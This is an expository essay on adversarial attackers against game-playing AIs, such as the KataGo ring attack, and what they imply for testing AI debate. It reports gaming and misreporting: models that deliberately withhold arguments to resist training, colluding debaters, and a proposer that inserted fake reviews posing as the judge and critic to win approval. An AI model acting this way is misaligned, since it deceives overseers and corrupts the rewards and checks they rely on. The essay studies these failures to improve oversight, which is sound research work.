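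Timbers and colleagues had to look at the games to learn how the attacker was winning, because the win rate alone could not show this. For the same reason, someone testing debaters would have to read the debates that the attacker won.

### The 2022 Go results

The published version adds Go experiments with two AlphaZero agents that differ in how their value networks learn. One, called MSE, learns from the final result of each game. The other, TD25, learns from the network's own estimates 25 moves later. TD25 was stronger head-to-head, and MSE won only 23.25% of their games. But TD25 lost more often to the attacker, which won about 40% of its games against TD25 and about 20% against MSE.

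If the players take each color equally often and both play optimally, they each average 50%. An attacker that wins 20% or 40% has therefore done worse than an exact copy of its opponent would, so its win rate provides no useful lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues then started the attacker against easier opponents. It trained first against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then continued training against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This curriculum addresses the problem they had met in chess, because the attacker can win some games from the beginning. They report results of around 90%. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, their graph shows 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The same paper estimates that the 800-simulation version played at least as well as a top-200 professional.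 Since 65% is above break-even, the attacker did demonstrate a weakness in a strong player here.

The main text of the published version doesn't describe how these attackers won, so it's unclear whether dead stones, which explain the 2020 result, also explain this one.

### Effort as a measure

Chess and Go involve no chance. If the frozen player also always makes the same move in the same position, its opponent can win every time by replaying a winning game. The best response therefore always wins, always draws or always loses with each color, so exploitability can take only a few values.

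This makes exploitability a poor guide to how good such a player is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is the better player. They suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by how much training the attacker needs.

In a Leduc poker example from the published version, a CFR+ player stopped after seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01, compared with 1 for a player that always folds. The attacker eventually won about the same amount from each, but it took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ player.

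The effort needed to beat a frozen player is informative, but it depends heavily on the attacker. By this measure, the chess agent would look almost infinitely robust after 100,000 batches, probably because the attacker started badly. In Go, a curriculum turned a losing attacker into a winning one even though its target stayed the same. Effort can therefore be compared between two frozen players only if the attacker's method and starting point are the same for both.

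The amount an attacker wins is more meaningful for debaters than for chess programs because it is averaged over many questions. A critic with a rare blind spot would get a very different score from one that accepts anything. On any single question, though, a deterministic critic and judge have the same problem as the chess program. A lie that works once will work every time, and the score won't measure how hard it was to find.

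### Attackers in other games

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyanszki and colleagues (2025) used learned attackers to track the exploitability of the program Solly as it learned Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds a private set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears in everyone's hands combined. The other players can raise the bid or challenge it.

Most of the attacks were on a three-player version with three digits per hand. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each position in the bidding order, playing against two frozen copies of Solly. Each attacker used a smaller network than Solly's and trained for a million steps, with a batch of 32 games per step.

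The attackers won about 1.0 unit per round against a copy of Solly frozen after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later copies. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Every unit one player wins comes from another, so three copies of Solly playing one another average zero across the three positions. The attackers' scores therefore estimate how much a player would gain by switching from Solly's strategy to the attacker's.

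Self-play removed the weaknesses that were easiest to find. Every attacker had the same training budget, so the drop from 1.0 to 0.25 could mean that the remaining weaknesses were smaller, or that a small network needed more training to find them. Dewey and colleagues describe the scores as lower bounds for this reason.

In the two-player version, Solly lost an average of 12 units per 100 hands to an attacker, with a standard error of 3. It had lost 4 units over 100 hands to elite human players, but with a standard error of 10, that result is indistinguishable from breaking even. The attacker's advantage was modest, and a hundred hands against experts would probably not have revealed a weakness of that size.

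Other researchers train attackers without tree search. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit hold'em, uses both local best response and an attacker trained by deep reinforcement learning. *NashPG* (2025) measures exact exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker. For larger games, it trains a new attacker from scratch at every checkpoint, using 10,000 updates of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

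A single attacker may perform poorly, so *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three. Two learn by different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the third looks one step ahead. The paper takes the highest of their scores as its estimate. This is still only a lower bound, but a single failure like the one in chess would no longer decide the result.

Self-play doesn't always make a program as hard to beat as Solly. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO attackers trained against frozen agents in the fighting game Street Fighter. Against agents whose two sides had learned independently, the attackers won 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the side of the screen. Agents trained against a league of opponents, a method meant to prevent this kind of exploitation, still lost 94% of the time on both sides.

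## Attackers that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learned by self-play, using a refined version of AlphaZero's method, and many players practice against it and use it to analyze their games. Its strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it looks at. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and better than any human above about 128 visits. DeepMind's attacker had beaten a program that may have been just short of superhuman strength.

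### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues' attacker plays whole games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. It trains only on its own moves, because its purpose is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to the weights, which they call gray-box access. Like DeepMind's attacker, it uses its access to predict the victim's replies. Running KataGo's full search for every predicted reply would be more accurate but far too slow, so the main attacker plans as if KataGo didn't search. This underestimates KataGo's strength, but the attacker still learned to beat it.

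The attacker starts from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the gray-box rule, and Wang and colleagues also thought that a network trained from scratch would explore more, whereas a copy might just become a better Go player. But such an attacker wins few games early in training, which is probably why DeepMind's chess attacker failed. KataGo's training method helps a little because it also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the attacker can learn something about Go from games it loses.

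Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, as DeepMind did in Go, with 28 stages for the main attacker. In the first 11, KataGo played without search, beginning with a small network from early in its training and ending with the strongest one. In the other 17, KataGo used the strongest network with search, and its visits increased from 2 to 131,072, mostly by doubling. The attacker moved on when it won more than half of its games in the early stages, and more than 75% in the later ones. They could build this curriculum because KataGo's whole training history is public. A lab could do the same to test its own debaters if it had saved copies of them during self-play.

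The early victims seem to have been mainly practice for the attacker. An attacker that could beat the small early network did poorly against later ones, and the final attacker did poorly against the small early network. Different versions of the same program had different weaknesses, so attacking an earlier version can't replace attacking the final one.

### The captured ring

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained found a scoring exploit much like the one DeepMind had found. It induced KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9% of their games when KataGo played without search. KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional human-style settings. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that KataGo was just following human conventions about dead stones.

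The researchers then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch also created a new weakness in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. The right play there is to pass, which the patched KataGo usually couldn't do. One attacker learned to set up these standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched program.

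The main attacker, trained from scratch against the patched program, instead wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and fills in the points around it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the attacker captures the ring.

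The table shows how this attacker did against the strongest 2022 network. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's win rate is wide, from about 58% to 84%, but it is entirely above break-even.

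If the attacker played each color equally often, a win rate of 97.3% implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

The attacker is bad at Go. It lost to human amateurs, and when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, novices beat it too. So there is a cycle in which professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Earlier research had argued that games like Go have fewer such cycles as players get stronger. KataGo is a clear counterexample, so we can't rely on more training to remove cycles among debaters.

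People can also use the attack. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The same player won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone handicap in his favor and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, a 2026 article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, so Shin doesn't seem to have won it by capturing a ring.

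Humans could learn the attack, which shows that it is a strategy rather than one winning game replayed. It works from many positions and against other programs. The attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak would normally win no games. Humans using the strategy have since beaten both programs and several others.

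KataGo had learned from more than 50 million training games. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Debaters will probably have had much less scrutiny. A long record of self-play and a high rating against ordinary opponents are therefore poor evidence that a critic has no serious weakness, and a trained attacker may be needed to find one.

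### Three defenses

From December 2022, Wu responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then resumed the attacker's training against the new network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, so KataGo's added training had not removed the weakness.

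*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first continued Wu's training on cyclic positions. By the end of 2023, after a year of this training, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker beat it 65% of the time at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from the retrained attacker to KataGo's training, and that attacker's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of its games by making KataGo form a larger, oblong ring.

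They also started one attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to capture rings, hoping to find a new attack. It learned one, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from capturing one back. The attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

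For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker was trained against the hardened program. With enough search, the final program beat every attacker from earlier rounds. The ninth attacker, trained against the final program, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits. Two other attackers, trained separately, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but did badly when KataGo searched more, so the defense gave partial protection. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

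Some of the intermediate programs looked more robust than they were. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight won relatively few games against the programs they had trained against, but the ninth attacker beat all three programs. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

The third defense used a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker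 won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Earlier attacker | Retrained attacker, 4,096 visits | Retrained attacker, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Low single digits | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% |

Every program in the table would have passed a test that reused an old attacker, and the same could easily happen with debaters. If researchers find a winning lie, train the critic to refute it and then run the same attacker again, a good result shows only that the critic can now handle that lie, not that it can handle a very similar one. Most of the retrained Go attackers still captured rings, with changes in the ring's size or the stones inside it that Tseng and colleagues say make almost no difference to a human defender.

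The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone are the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions, though they say the cause could also be a more general problem with deep learning. They didn't test this by training a program another way. If self-play is the cause, there is more reason to worry about debaters trained the same way.

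### Whether the weakness is still there

Later networks may be less vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with both convolutional and transformer layers and tests it against the original ring attacker. The paper reports that this network is more robust than a convolutional one of similar size but still misplays some cyclic positions. The test does not show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

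By August 2026, KataGo itself had released a transformer network. The Go analysis service AI Sensei's announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports that it plays significantly better at about the same speed and misreads fewer complicated fights. Those results concern ordinary play, which was already superhuman in 2022, when the attack worked best. The attacks in both KataGo papers targeted older networks, so it's an open question whether a retrained attacker would beat this one. Go Magic's undated interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, also lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. The published tests show that ring attacks have become harder to carry out since 2022, but none shows that the weakness is gone.

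### Where the comparison with debate is weak

It should be easy to build a robust Go program because, as Tseng and colleagues point out, the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and the programs are already far better than humans. A debater can say almost anything, so an attacker in debate has many more options. But a critic that understands language might recognize a reworded lie more easily than KataGo recognizes a differently shaped ring. The Go results don't show which of these differences matters more.

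The larger difference is that Go's rules determine the winner exactly, while a debate judge can be wrong. When KataGo loses a ring that it could have saved, the mistake is KataGo's. A lie may win a debate either because the critic missed a refutation or because of judge hacking, and training the critic would help only with missed refutations.

Even in Go, an attacker learned to exploit approximate scoring. While training the attacker that later discovered the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues cut games off after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, and the attacker learned to drag games out to the limit. The researchers worried that it would stall in positions that counted as wins but would have lost if play had continued. Counting games that hit the limit as losses reduced their share from 59% to 22%, and the share fell to zero only when stalling was penalized more than the worst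 ordinary defeat. A debate attacker always trains against an approximate scorer, the judge, whose errors can't be fixed by adding one rule.

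## The UK AI Security Institute's proposal to retrain the critic against a frozen proposer

Exploitability directly measures how well a Go program does its job, because the program only has to win. A debater that nobody can beat may still be lying. Buhl and colleagues address this difference between winning and being honest in their safety case sketch, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

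A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent by debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. The argument makes four claims:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
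2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

### Equilibrium without honesty

A best-response test gives evidence only about whether training has reached an equilibrium. In the 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau explains that researchers need a debate game that is honest at equilibrium, and then evidence that training has reached one.

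The honesty claim needs its own support. For example, suppose the judge holds the common misconception that a p-value of 0.01 makes a hypothesis 99% likely to be true, and the debaters are debating how likely a hypothesis is after an experiment with that p-value. The honest answer, that the p-value alone isn't enough to determine this, wins 60% of debates whatever the critic does. The false answer, 99%, wins 80% if the critic correctly explains the mistake and 90% if the critic does anything else.

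If the proposer always gives the false answer and the critic always explains the mistake, neither can do better by switching. The proposer's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 if it were honest, and the critic's would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 if it said something else. NashConv is 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0, so even perfect attackers would find nothing to exploit, although the proposer is wrong every time. In the toy game, by contrast, the proposer was truthful and the critic was exploitable.

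Buhl and colleagues treat judge error as part of the honesty claim. They expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry about systematic ones, such as favoring arguments that exploit human biases. They suggest comparing judgments with known answers in fields like mathematics, but note that good results there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. They add that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad. In the p-value example, a proposer that had never tried the false answer would be honest, but it would learn to lie if it explored more.

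### Exploration hacking

Even with a perfect judge, training may stop at a local equilibrium that is far from a global one. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, though they call this mostly a hunch. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model can keep a behavior from becoming more common by never trying it. For example, a debater might know a good counterargument but never use it, so that people don't learn about it.

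The forum post *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking* formally defines exploration hacking by two conditions. The model almost never produces the well-rewarded behavior on some of its training prompts, but it is capable of that behavior. Evidence of this capability could be that the model produces the behavior when someone rewords the prompt or slightly changes the model's weights.

The post uses GRPO, a common training algorithm, to show why exploration matters. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a critic samples eight critiques and each earns a reward of 0.4, all the scores are zero and the critic learns nothing from the rewards. If one of the eight earned 0.9, it would score about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training would strongly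 reinforce it. A model can therefore keep withholding a strong critique only if it almost never samples it.

The critic in the toy game also failed to use a good rebuttal, R2, but only because it had never needed it. Exploration hacking is harder to deal with because it is deliberate, and a model that deliberately withholds an argument in ordinary training may also withhold it during a test. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning in this way can succeed, and that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their training.

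### What would count as a guarantee

The safety case requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on much reward by leaving strategies untried. One attraction is that researchers wouldn't have to define or detect scheming. They would only have to measure how much reward is left to gain. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas:

- Train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
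- Sample many responses from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much exploration the debaters should be capable of.
- Use interpretability methods to judge whether training stopped because of an equilibrium or because of poor exploration.
- Analyze small changes to the weights, to find out whether some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
- Build models that exploration hack on purpose, and study which countermeasures work on them.
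- Keep training the critic by adversarial reinforcement learning while the proposer stays fixed.

They don't yet know how to get robust guarantees from any of these, and they call this a major gap in the argument. They strongly expect the solution to need new techniques for looking inside models.

A commenter on Buhl and colleagues' forum post was more pessimistic, arguing that a complete solution would have to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even a password it would never find by trial and error. The commenter thought this would be almost as hard as aligning the AI.

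### Retraining the critic

The last idea on the list is a best-response test. Buhl and colleagues describe it in one sentence, but the steps are fairly clear. The same system plays both roles, so the developer freezes one copy as the proposer and keeps training another as the critic, with the same judge. The developer then compares the proposer's average reward before and after this extra training. If it hasn't fallen significantly, they would count this as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking.

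With p as the frozen proposer and c as the critic before the extra training, NashConv splits into the two players' possible gains:

NashConv = [max over p′ of V(p′, c) − V(p, c)] + [V(p, c) − min over c′ of V(p, c′)]

The first bracket is what a better proposer could gain against the current critic, and the second is what a better critic could gain against the current proposer. The fall in the proposer's reward gives a lower bound on the second bracket but no information about the first.

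The pessimistic commenter expected further reinforcement learning always to improve debaters' performance. If so, retraining the critic will nearly always lower the proposer's reward a little, and the developer needs to decide in advance how large a fall counts as "significant".

### If the reward falls

If the proposer's average reward falls after the critic is retrained, the old critic was not playing a best response. The average reward doesn't show whether the new critic found valid refutations or learned to mislead the judge.

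Suppose the proposer answers half the questions correctly. It wins 80% of debates on those and 50% on the rest, for an average of 65%. A new critic that finds real errors might cut the win rate on wrong answers from 50% to 10%, which lowers the average to 45%. Another critic might learn to invent convincing errors and cut the win rate on correct answers from 80% to 40%, which also lowers the average to 45%.

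On questions with known answers, the developer can tell these cases apart by scoring correct and incorrect answers separately. A trick that works on any answer should lower the proposer's win rate on both, because the critic can win with it against correct answers too. This check isn't available on the questions for which people most need debate. Judge hacking is also a practical concern, and Kenton and colleagues measured it in their debate experiments.

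A fall also doesn't mean that the new critic is better in general. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a Go model trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength quickly becomes a bad Go player, because it learns habits that work only against that opponent. The attacker that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs is an extreme example. A developer should therefore be wary of putting the retrained critic straight back into use.

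### If it doesn't fall

The reassuring explanation is that the proposer's answers are sound, so the critic has nothing left to find. The proposer could also be lying to a judge that no critic can correct, as in the p-value example. Or it could be making what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find.

The critic may also be a poor learner. DeepMind's chess attacker found no weaknesses in a mediocre program, and debate may be harder to learn than chess. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. A developer could test the learner by planting a weakness in a proposer or critic and seeing whether the learner finds it.

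The retrained critic may avoid the same arguments as before, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. It starts from the old critic's weights, so it can inherit a gap by accident, like the toy-game attacker that began as a copy of the proposer. If the model is exploration hacking, it may keep avoiding a refutation throughout the test.

According to *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking*, when a model completely avoids well-rewarded behavior, its reward stays flat throughout training. In the frozen-proposer test, a flat reward for the critic means that the proposer's reward doesn't fall. Buhl and colleagues would take this as evidence against exploration hacking by the proposer, but successful exploration hacking by the critic would produce the same result.

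Starting the critic from a different model would make this less likely, though a weaker model might miss refutations because it isn't capable of finding them. Another option is to fine-tune the critic first on examples of good refutations. The framework post cites evidence that demonstrations can restore abilities a model has been hiding. But someone has to supply the demonstrations, and they may not help with a kind of refutation nobody has thought of.

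### Whose arguments the test can reveal

Buhl and colleagues present the test as a check on the proposer, but retraining the critic mainly reveals arguments the old critic failed to make. Suppose the proposer wins 60% of debates and knows an argument that would win 80% against any critic, but never uses it. The game value is then at least 0.8, so the proposer's exploitability is at least 0.2. If the old critic was already doing as well as any critic could against the weaker arguments, retraining it leaves the proposer's reward at 0.6. The proposer then passes the test despite withholding a better argument, which is the behavior the test is supposed to detect.

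Only the opposite attack, which uses a fresh proposer, could find the withheld argument and raise the reward from 0.6 to 0.8. That gain appears in the first bracket of the formula.

The published test makes more sense as a check for collusion. Buhl, writing as Marie_DB in the forum discussion, describes a debater that deliberately doesn't point out a flaw in its opponent's argument. Pointing it out would earn more reward, so if further exploration brings no significant gain, that is some evidence against collusion. In this case the critic is the one withholding an argument, so retraining the critic is the right experiment.

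### Reading success from the prover's payoff

The safety case is written for prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. The proposer is called the prover and the critic is called the estimator. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. The prover earns reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and in the last round humans judge what is true.

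Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. Their argument depends on two bounds. Let d be the depth of the debate, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to mistakes: if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance. Then, on nearly all questions,

payoff available to an honest prover ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

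provided that the prover can support its answers with arguments this stable and knows the answers to the subclaims. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps its average payoff down to

payoff ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 2, an honest prover can get at least 1/8, or 0.125. A prover that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.075 plus the margin. A payoff near 0.125 would then mean that the prover is nearly always right.

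But the upper bound holds only against a good enough estimator, and the theorem guarantees only that one exists. The proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure. A trained estimator may be much worse. Suppose it makes the same error as the prover and gives the wrong answer a probability of 1. The prover receives 0.125 at the start for agreeing with the estimator. If it then calls every later estimate about right, its score doesn't change. It finishes with 0.125, the same as an honest prover, despite giving a false answer. Shared errors of this kind are especially likely when both debaters start from the same model.

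A high payoff is good evidence only if the estimator is close to a best response, and testing this requires retraining the estimator against the frozen prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend something similar during training, with several estimator updates for each prover update.

Their equilibrium theorem also indicates how large a fall matters. To guarantee that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions in this example, the theorem requires, among other things, that neither side could gain as much as 0.00125 (1% of the honest payoff) by changing its strategy. A fall too small to notice in a noisy experiment could therefore invalidate the guarantee.

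### An attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on questions about long passages of text. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims. They trained the estimator at every iteration to make its probabilities match the judges' verdicts, and they trained the prover at every fifth iteration.

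Training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to one another, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or made the debate uninformative. Their measurements support uninformative debate better than exploitation. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results. If the prover had learned to exploit the estimator, its behavior should have changed more and it should have earned a higher reward.

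Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small models aren't the whole explanation. Their experiments can't really separate the two explanations, because the debates were shallow, the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only about 120 iterations, and the judges' verdicts were noisy. They also used the 2025 version of the protocol, whose main theorem contained an error that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected, but the failures don't seem to depend on that error. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute prover-estimator debate.

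The prover's low payoff correctly indicated that training had failed, but not why. The estimator's results are more useful for judging the frozen-proposer test, because the estimator was in effect training against a fixed prover. It had direct feedback on which subclaims were true, which a critic in the proposed test would not have, and it still didn't reliably improve. If a critic like this had failed to lower a frozen proposer's reward, that would have been almost no evidence that the proposer was sound. Guan and Hou suggest first training the estimator on a cleaned-up set of subclaims until it improves on subclaims it hasn't seen, and only then letting it play against a prover.

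## Google DeepMind's debate training and attacks on the judge

Guan and Hou's debaters hardly learned to debate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more capable models and a simpler game, and their debaters did learn. In their August 2026 paper, they studied whether debate gives better training rewards than a judge working alone. In several runs, some models trained while others stayed fixed. These runs can be interpreted as partial tests of what an attacker would find, although Kenton and colleagues don't propose this interpretation or describe any of their runs as a best-response test.

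### The experiment

A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class network plays both debaters, and the frozen judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure how often the proposer and the judge were right.

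The judge can solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so a weaker model judges a stronger one for most of training. The judge sees what the debaters write in the debate but not their private reasoning. It rules on the proposer's final answer, not on the reasoning behind it.

To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

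MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. For example, if 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones, its accuracy is 90% and its MCC is 0.73. If the proposer then learns to get almost every answer accepted, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 76%, but MCC falls to 0.17. MCC also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers.

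The table lists the runs that come closest to best-response tests.

| Model trained | Held fixed | Source of reward | Nearest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Judge | Judge's votes | Attack on the judge, with no critic |
| Proposer | Judge and critic | Judge's votes | Fresh proposer against a frozen critic |
| Critic | Judge and proposer | Correct answers | Fresh critic against a frozen proposer |
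| Both debaters | Judge | Judge's votes | Attack on the judge from both sides |

### Training against the judge alone

The baseline has no critic, and training rewards the proposer for whatever wins the judge's votes. Because the judge never changes, the proposer is an attacker learning a best response to it.

The attack worked. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer had learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or the absent critic and approved its own solution. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

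One late solution, which is an example of this, concerns a boss who drops nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types from the top and has finished letter 8 by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterward. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and counted 128 orders. But letter 9 might already be finished, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct count is 704. The proposer added made-up reviews after its calculation, in which the critic found no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument, called it sound and accepted the answer.

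Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways of protecting the judge without a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and steepened the decline that followed.

A model can learn to fool a judge larger than itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school mathematics against frozen judges. Most of the judges were larger than the model in training, and some were about 16 times its size. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose more than four points above its starting level, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% and the judge accepted practically every answer.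 Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers it saw during training. One of these was a fluent solution that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

The larger of Wang's two models gained about five points when it was rewarded for correct answers, so the judges were probably the reason its accuracy stayed flat when they supplied the reward. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy it trains. In Wang's two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled sooner, which suggests that the judge's own accuracy matters more than the gap between judge and policy. However, twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations.

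### Adding a critic that also learns

In the main debate runs, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer and critic together and limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The proposer's reward rose less than in the baseline, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of declining.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
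| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

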